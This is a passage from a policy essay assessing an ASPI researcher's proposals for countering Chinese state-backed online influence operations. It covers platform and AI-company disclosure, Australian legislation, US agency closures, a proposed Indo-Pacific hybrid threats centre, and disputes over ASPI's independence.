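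Zhang and colleagues also propose letting Australian investigators obtain metadata from fake accounts, which could include login times and IP addresses. They suggest treating platforms as "service providers" under Australia's interception law and using an existing agreement with the US to request data from American companies. This could help police prove that a foreign state was involved. It is risky because investigators would have to judge an account fake before seeing the metadata, which might show that it belonged to a real dissident. Zhang and colleagues say that access must be necessary and proportionate, with strict independent oversight to prevent political misuse.

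Zhang and Cave wanted the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the media regulator, to make platforms restore academics' access to data, which Twitter had cut off in May 2023. In 2024 Zhang also called for platforms to publish archives of the networks they remove. Only Twitter and Meta had published such datasets about Chinese operations, most recently in October 2022. Archives would let outsiders check a platform's conclusions, which they cannot do from a press release alone.

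### AI companies

After finding commercial AI avatars in the campaign against Taiwan's ruling party, Zhang asked OpenAI to publish threat reports, as social media companies do, on states and others who misuse its products. He also wrote in The Strategist that companies such as Synthesia and D-ID, which sell talking avatars, must check their clients more rigorously. If they do not, he argued, governments should consider making generative AI companies liable for defamation or for facilitating electoral interference.

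Customer checks might have helped in Taiwan, where D-ID had a paying customer, but a state can pay through a front company. Reviewing scripts might work better, since a video accusing a president of promiscuity days before an election is suspicious regardless of who paid for it. However, the company would then be reading its customers' political speech.

Zhang doesn't say when a company should be liable. A company liable for every defamatory video would probably refuse a lot of legitimate satire and criticism, but D-ID would probably have escaped liability under a rule that covered only companies that knowingly helped.

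OpenAI began publishing threat reports, the best-known answer to Zhang's proposal, in early 2024, at about the time of his article, but there is no evidence that he prompted them. He has since joined the company. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) listed him as a member of its Intelligence and Investigations staff, who track misuse by Chinese actors, so The Org's profile of him is out of date.

The reports can be very informative. According to the February 2026 report, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag named in the progress report and found it on several platforms, in posts with tiny audiences.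 The user also claimed that 300 people in one province worked on such operations. ASPI had to infer that kind of detail from office hours and misplaced screenshots.

Other AI companies publish similar reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links to one from Anthropic, and CyberScoop compares OpenAI's February findings with Google's from the same month. OpenAI's later reports also covered Russia. *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) describes a fake index of countries' "sovereignty". *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI exposed a Russian front organisation in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for.

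Social media platforms and AI companies disclose influence operations voluntarily, and each company decides which cases to publish and how much to reveal. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) attributed one set of accounts to a private Chinese technology firm working for provincial governments, but named neither the firm nor the province. Zhang had urged governments to name such bodies.

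That report also shows why outsiders need the data, since only OpenAI could see the prompts. Those accounts had complained that AI data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills. A network linked to a separate set of accounts had spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI builds data centres and sells ChatGPT, so it benefits if readers associate such complaints with Beijing. It did acknowledge that the concerns about energy prices were legitimate, and it found almost no engagement with the posts.

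An AI company also sees only part of an operation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the Russian group used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see the group creating campaign content. OpenAI said it could not prove or disprove all of the Chinese user's claims, some of which only social media companies could check.

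Open-weight models are a larger gap. Anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, so the developer can't check who is using them or report their prompts. The Chinese user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, and because it sells closed models, it has an interest in how open ones compare. But after ChatGPT refused to help the user, the campaign against Takaichi apparently went ahead without it. Developers of open models could in principle be held liable, but a Western court would struggle to enforce this against a company in China.

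Disclosure requirements for AI companies would still catch some operators. Both groups in the June 2026 report used ChatGPT even though they had Chinese alternatives, and OpenAI could not tell why. But social media platforms can detect a network of fake accounts regardless of which model was used to write the posts, so disclosure by platforms matters more.

### Canberra's response

Zhang told the Senate inquiry in April 2023 that Australia should require platforms to disclose covert state-backed operations. The committee went further that August, with a first recommendation that large platforms be required to disclose foreign interference and every takedown of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, explain how and when they found each network, and give independent researchers access. Platforms that broke the rules would be fined, and the home affairs minister could ban repeat offenders as a last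 resort. Requiring companies to report takedowns avoids much of the difficulty over thresholds, because they would not have to prove who was behind a network.

The Australian Government supported this recommendation "in principle" in June 2024, but relied on its planned misinformation bill to implement it. It fully supported recommendation 11, which called for options to counter AI-generated disinformation and foreign interference. It promised further analysis by the Home Affairs and industry departments, but no new duties for AI companies.

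The government had released a draft of the misinformation bill in June 2023. It would have given ACMA powers to demand information from platforms, to register and enforce an industry code and, if the code failed, to impose its own standard. The draft defined misinformation as false, misleading or deceptive content that could contribute to serious harm, and disinformation as such content spread with intent to deceive or cause serious harm.

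Meta warned that officials could abuse the powers or inadvertently chill legitimate political speech. The barrister Peter Clarke called the definition of harm "so vague as to be dangerous". The communications department denied that the bill would chill debate, but conceded that it would censor some people who unintentionally shared falsehoods that caused serious harm.

The Senate Select Committee on Foreign Interference through Social Media also presents ASPI as a critic of these definitions. It cites Emily Mosely, a colleague of Zhang's, who complained that unclear wording left platforms to decide what to take down. But Mosely spoke on 20 April 2023, two months before the draft appeared, so she can't have been commenting on it.

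The bill suited Zhang's purpose poorly. Officials told the committee that it focused on content and harm, not on intent or source, but influence operations are defined by who is behind them. The 2023 campaign in Australia used true stories about robodebt and mortgage stress, which a test for false content would miss. Zhang and Cave still saw ACMA's new powers as a way to mandate disclosure. The version the government introduced in September 2024 counted inauthentic behaviour as a sign of disinformation, but the free-speech objections continued. In November the communications minister, Michelle Rowland, withdrew the bill because it could not pass the Senate.

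Compulsory disclosure was lost with the bill, although platforms can list the fake networks they have removed without anyone having to rule on what is true. A separate bill limited to disclosure would have been easier to defend.

Two years later, Australia still relies on the voluntary code. According to Telecompaper's *ACMA calls for more consistent reporting under Australian disinformation code*, ACMA called for more consistent reporting by the code's seven signatories in November 2026, citing gaps in standardised metrics. DIGI removed X, where the 2023 campaign was most active, from the code in November 2023.

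Parliament has since passed a broader law, the Digital Duty of Care. Reuters' *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026) reports that the law carries fines of up to 5% of global revenue and has drawn criticism from free-speech advocates. The law also covers AI chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. It does not take effect for another year, and it targets seriously harmful material and conduct, which probably would not include fake accounts complaining about bank closures.

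### The American objection

US proposals for platform transparency have done no better. The Honest Ads Act of 2017 would have required platforms to disclose who paid for political advertising, but it was never seriously considered, according to MediaWell's *Disinformation and the Business of the Consumer Internet*. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would have given approved researchers access to platforms' data, also stalled. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2022) described Congress as deadlocked on content moderation and proposed voluntary international guidelines instead.

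In 2022, California passed a law requiring large platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories including hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference. X sued, arguing that the state was forcing it to speak and pressing it to remove lawful posts. In September 2024, a federal appeals court found that the reporting rules probably violated the First Amendment, and California later agreed not to enforce them.

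The court objected to making companies state their opinions on contested categories. Reporting that a company removed 130 linked accounts on a certain date is closer to stating a fact, so a narrow version of Zhang's proposal might survive a similar challenge. But calling the accounts "state-backed" is a judgement, which a company could refuse to make.

The European Union already requires large platforms to give researchers data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access, and senior US officials denounced the fine as censorship. If Australia adopted Zhang's rules for American platforms, it could expect a similar reaction.

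## Support for open-source investigators

Compulsory disclosure would give outside researchers better data, but they would still need funding, which Zhang wants governments to provide. He also wants governments to make more use of open-source investigation, which identifies operations from publicly available data such as posts, account records and procurement notices.

### Speed and secrecy

In January 2024, Zhang wrote in The Strategist that Taiwan's civil organisations often investigate malicious online activity before government agencies can respond, and that they answer false stories as these spread.

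Open-source investigators' findings are also easier to share. An intelligence agency may not want to show an operator's intercepted messages to a foreign government, because that could reveal how it got them, but a think tank that traces the same operator through Weibo posts has no secret source to protect. Zhang and colleagues argue that the low classification of open-source findings should help allies exchange intelligence on influence operations. They also want governments or security companies to offer training so that more people can verify information and assess whether a state is behind it.

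Open-source investigations would be most useful to countries that don't routinely share secrets with each other. Zhang suggested that India and Taiwan jointly investigate the accounts that had attacked Lai Ching-te while posting about Manipur. Anyone can look up those accounts, so either government could give the other a list without revealing secret methods. But he also asked Taiwan to share an intelligence memo about something public posts could hardly have revealed, a December 2023 meeting at which senior Chinese propaganda, security and defence officials consolidated their operations against Taiwan's election.

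Zhang and colleagues also note that Chinese procurement contracts, a source of public evidence, often disappear from the web after someone draws attention to them. They advise researchers to spend less time on the stories that fake accounts spread and more on the servers and devices behind the accounts. But platforms and cloud companies hold most of the records about servers, so following this advice would make outside investigators more dependent on those companies.

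### Exporting Taiwan's approach

Zhang credits groups including Doublethink Lab, which studies Chinese influence operations; Cofacts, whose volunteers check messages that the public sends in; and Kuma Academy, which teaches civil defence. These groups may well have helped, but his article can't show how much, because he doesn't compare Taiwan with a similar place that lacked such groups, and the forged DNA test was so poor that it might have failed anyway.

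Some of their work would transfer easily between countries. A Taiwanese team that recognised a set of accounts could warn Indian officials about them. The same team would struggle to judge a rumour about Manipur, which takes local knowledge, and readers there would have little reason to trust the team. A country without fact-checkers would have to develop that local knowledge and trust itself, probably over years.

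Open-source investigators would also need enough political freedom to work. In July 2023, Zhang and Cave, writing in The Strategist, asked journalists and civil-society groups to look further into links between organised crime and the Chinese state in Southeast Asia. The casino they had studied was apparently in Myanmar, where the military government jails journalists. Anyone investigating it would probably have to work from abroad, which is one reason to want a regional body.

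### The hybrid threats centre

Zhang and colleagues want Indo-Pacific democracies to establish a regional centre to study hybrid threats, which are hostile acts short of war that combine several means, such as hacking, economic pressure and disinformation. Their model is the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE) in Helsinki, which provides training, exercises and research for EU and NATO countries.

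The new centre could be decentralised, which Zhang and colleagues thought would help win over the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Pacific Islands Forum. The Quad countries (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) would make long-term commitments. EU countries and the UK could provide further support, and technology companies would supply technical help. An earlier ASPI proposal, published in The Strategist in 2022, emphasised independence more. Under that proposal, the centre's core would be in a strong democracy, ideally with legal protection for its operations and data.

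Many Southeast Asian governments avoid taking sides between Washington and Beijing, so they might stay away from a project backed by the Quad, even if it had many local offices. Taiwan has some of the most useful experience, but no ASEAN member recognises it diplomatically, which could complicate its involvement.

The most original part of the proposal is the "influence operation range". Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks on which teams practise attack and defence, and Zhang and colleagues want something similar for propaganda. They don't give a design, but a simple experiment might show volunteers a copy of a social media site, with a fake campaign added to the feed for a randomly chosen half of them. Everyone would then answer the same questions about, say, a candidate. Because the groups were chosen at random, a clear difference between their answers would probably be the campaign's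 effect.

Nobody made that comparison in Taiwan, so a range could be valuable, but it would need many volunteers to detect a small effect. If half of people would support the candidate without the campaign, researchers would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point fall at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 9,800 in each group to detect a two-point fall, which can decide an election. The experiment would also miss the harm for which Zhang has the best evidence, because no ethics board would let researchers subject volunteers to threats and sexual smears.

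Nobody has built the centre. IAI, an Italian think tank, wrote in July 2025 that two comparable proposals "have not eventuated so far". The closest equivalent is a NATO-funded virtual network, described in The Strategist's *New research hub assesses shared security challenges in the Indo-Pacific and Euro-Atlantic*. It launched in February 2026 and connects ASPI with other think tanks and universities in Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. The network is a public-engagement project and has no members from India, Southeast Asia or the Pacific islands.

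The EU has also asked ASPI to study whether European and Indo-Pacific governments could run a shared framework on hybrid threats, according to The Strategist's *EU and Australia in pole-position to lead an inter-regional hybrid-threats framework*. ASPI found 40 existing regional efforts, most limited to one area, subject or task, and favours a light platform to coordinate work across them. A possible objection is that governments should fix some of these efforts before adding another. ASPI is an awkward choice to judge that because it has proposed a centre itself.

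A centre modelled on Hybrid CoE in Helsinki might not do much investigating either. Its paper on China and Russia, *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026), relied on desk research and an expert workshop. Hanhijärvi finished collecting data in September 2025 and published the paper in March 2026. Research like this helps officials follow a trend, but it won't detect a network of fake accounts in the week before an election.

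The United States has meanwhile left the original, Hybrid CoE, which it helped to found. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on 7 January 2026, along with withdrawals from 65 other international organisations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) called the organisations' work contrary to American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats* objected that the administration still called cybersecurity a priority. Hybrid CoE continues with 35 participating states, so this kind of body can survive without the US. Zhang's version would have to get its long-term funding from the other three Quad members.

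### The end of the Global Engagement Center

The US State Department's Global Engagement Center funded the April 2023 report. The Center began in 2016 and had a budget of $61 million and more than 120 staff, according to KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation*. It closed in December 2024, when Congress let its mandate expire. The State Department replaced it with a lower-profile office, Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed in April 2025.

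Rubio said the operation had cost taxpayers more than $50 million a year and had spent millions to "silence and censor" Americans. He gave no details in his statement. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the Center "an un-American assault on free speech" in the committee's *Chairman Mast Applauds Ending of Biden-Era Censorship Program* (2025).

In December 2023, Texas's attorney general and two conservative outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, made a more specific complaint. Their lawsuit alleged that the State Department, through two organisations that received money from the Center, had funded technology that could make disfavoured news outlets unprofitable. If true, this was a serious misuse of an office meant to counter foreign propaganda. But Congress could have banned grants that affect American media and kept the rest. The complaint doesn't apply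 to Zhang's report, which was about fake accounts run from China. The charge of waste is harder to assess, because neither side has shown what the Center's spending achieved.

Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said that the closure ceded "the global information space to our adversaries". In *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X*, Uren (2026) argues that the closure left detection largely to private companies, some of which don't care. Uren used to work at ASPI and dealt with the Center, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his example is a good one. Rubio's own cable of spring 2026 told American embassies to expose foreign propaganda and suggested X's Community Notes as a tool. Community Notes lets users add corrections to individual posts but does little to uncover the network behind them. The cable also told embassies to recruit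 local influencers to carry American messages, which will make it harder for Washington to complain when Beijing does the same.

The closures were part of a wider retreat. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard later ordered the Foreign Malign Influence Center to scale down, and it would pass its work to other intelligence agencies, according to Oxford Analytica's *AI has enhanced China's US disinformation campaigns*. The administration also cut funding for Radio Free Asia, whose fact-checkers had examined the forged DNA test before Zhang did. The freeze on US foreign aid interrupted some of ASPI's American-funded research on China.

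Washington had not rebuilt much of this by the 2026 midterms. In July, the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) described the government as underprepared for Chinese and Russian influence attempts. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, renewed some election support in September, but election officials said it came too late and that staff cuts had weakened working relationships (DiMolfetta, *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*, 2026). In October, states and companies were still reporting less federal help (DiMolfetta, *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say*, 2026). Universities have filled part of the gap, as when the Clemson team exposed the pro-China network on X, but they often depend on federal grants too.

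### Australian money

The Australian government is the obvious alternative funder. In 2024 it commissioned the former diplomat Peter Varghese to review its spending on strategic policy research. He recommended awarding five-year grants through open competition and ending government funding for ASPI's Washington office. The government accepted both recommendations.

The competition opened in September 2026 with $59 million over five years, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *Government announces strategic policy program* (2026). That is about $11.8 million a year for research on every kind of national security question. The Global Engagement Center's annual budget was more than five times as large, in a stronger currency, though it paid for far more than research. The Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Strategic Policy Grants Program announcement* (2026) reported a record 199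 applications for the old scheme's last round, of which only 15 succeeded.

Longer grants would suit investigators who need to follow a network for years. But applicants should consider the government's research priorities, and in the November 2026 podcast episode *What are think tanks for?*, Lim asks how that fits with Varghese's wish for more competing policy advice. Zhang has repeatedly criticised Canberra's response to foreign interference, and an investigator whose next five years of salary depended on Canberra might be more careful about doing so.

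### The dispute over ASPI's independence

The Chinese government has long said that ASPI produces the findings its funders want. In November 2020 the Chinese embassy in Canberra gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances, including government funding for an "anti-China think tank". China's foreign ministry has also attacked ASPI for taking money from the US government and arms manufacturers. ASPI does take money from both, but Australia's defence department has been its largest funder.

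The US government's funding of the April 2023 report is uncomfortable because the report treated criticism of American spying as Chinese propaganda in its main example, Operation Honey Badger. The accounts were still fake, and ASPI says it keeps control of its research and editorial judgements, but a funder can influence which operations get studied without changing the text.

Some Australian critics make the same objection, most fully in the Australian Citizens Party's *ASPI’s ‘cyber-interference’ allegations*, from August 2023. The party complains that ASPI's own staff reviewed the report, alongside anonymous outsiders from industry and government. This is a fair criticism, since readers can't tell whether the anonymous reviewers had a stake in the findings. The party also points out that office hours alone don't place an operator in China, since Western Australia and several countries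 share Beijing's time zone, but ASPI had other evidence too.

The party made a stronger case about the casino accounts. Zhang and Cave had described a half-sentence about a Communist Party meeting as propaganda, but the party traced it to the defunct website of the China Geological Survey. A spammer could have copied it as filler. However, the party was wrong to call this the only example. Zhang and Cave had also quoted an account from a group promoting the casino as calling Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, a "cult".

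ASPI can reply that it publishes its methods. In its April 2023 report, it names its software and sources and admits that it probably missed better-hidden operations. This lets critics check the reasoning, as the Citizens Party did. To repeat the work, they would also need the original posts, which can disappear when a platform suspends the accounts. *The Washington Post* started its parallel reporting from ASPI's list, so it was checking ASPI's leads.

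The platforms' takedowns are a stronger reply, because the companies can see login data that ASPI can't. In August 2019 Twitter released details of 936 accounts from a network of about 200,000 and said it had "reliable evidence" of a state-backed operation. Meta found links to people associated with the Chinese government. Google removed 210 YouTube channels but didn't say who was responsible. In August 2023 Meta removed about 7,700 more Facebook accounts and linked Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. However, these datasets also contain material that isn't propaganda. The Citizens Party noticed that one of the most-shared links in the Chinese data on an ASPI website led to a British hamper company.

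There is good outside support for the claims that Spamouflage exists, that it has links to the Chinese state and that police take part in such operations. Radio Free Asia's fact-checkers also judged the Taiwanese DNA test a probable fake. Meta identified the network that Zhang connected to the test, but the connection was ASPI's inference. ASPI's suspicions about the Yancheng police, Qi An Xin and the casino have much less outside support. The *Post*'s two profile pictures slightly strengthen the Yancheng case, but the other two suspicions rest on ASPI's work alone. A government would most need to confirm these three suspicions before naming or sanctioning anyone.
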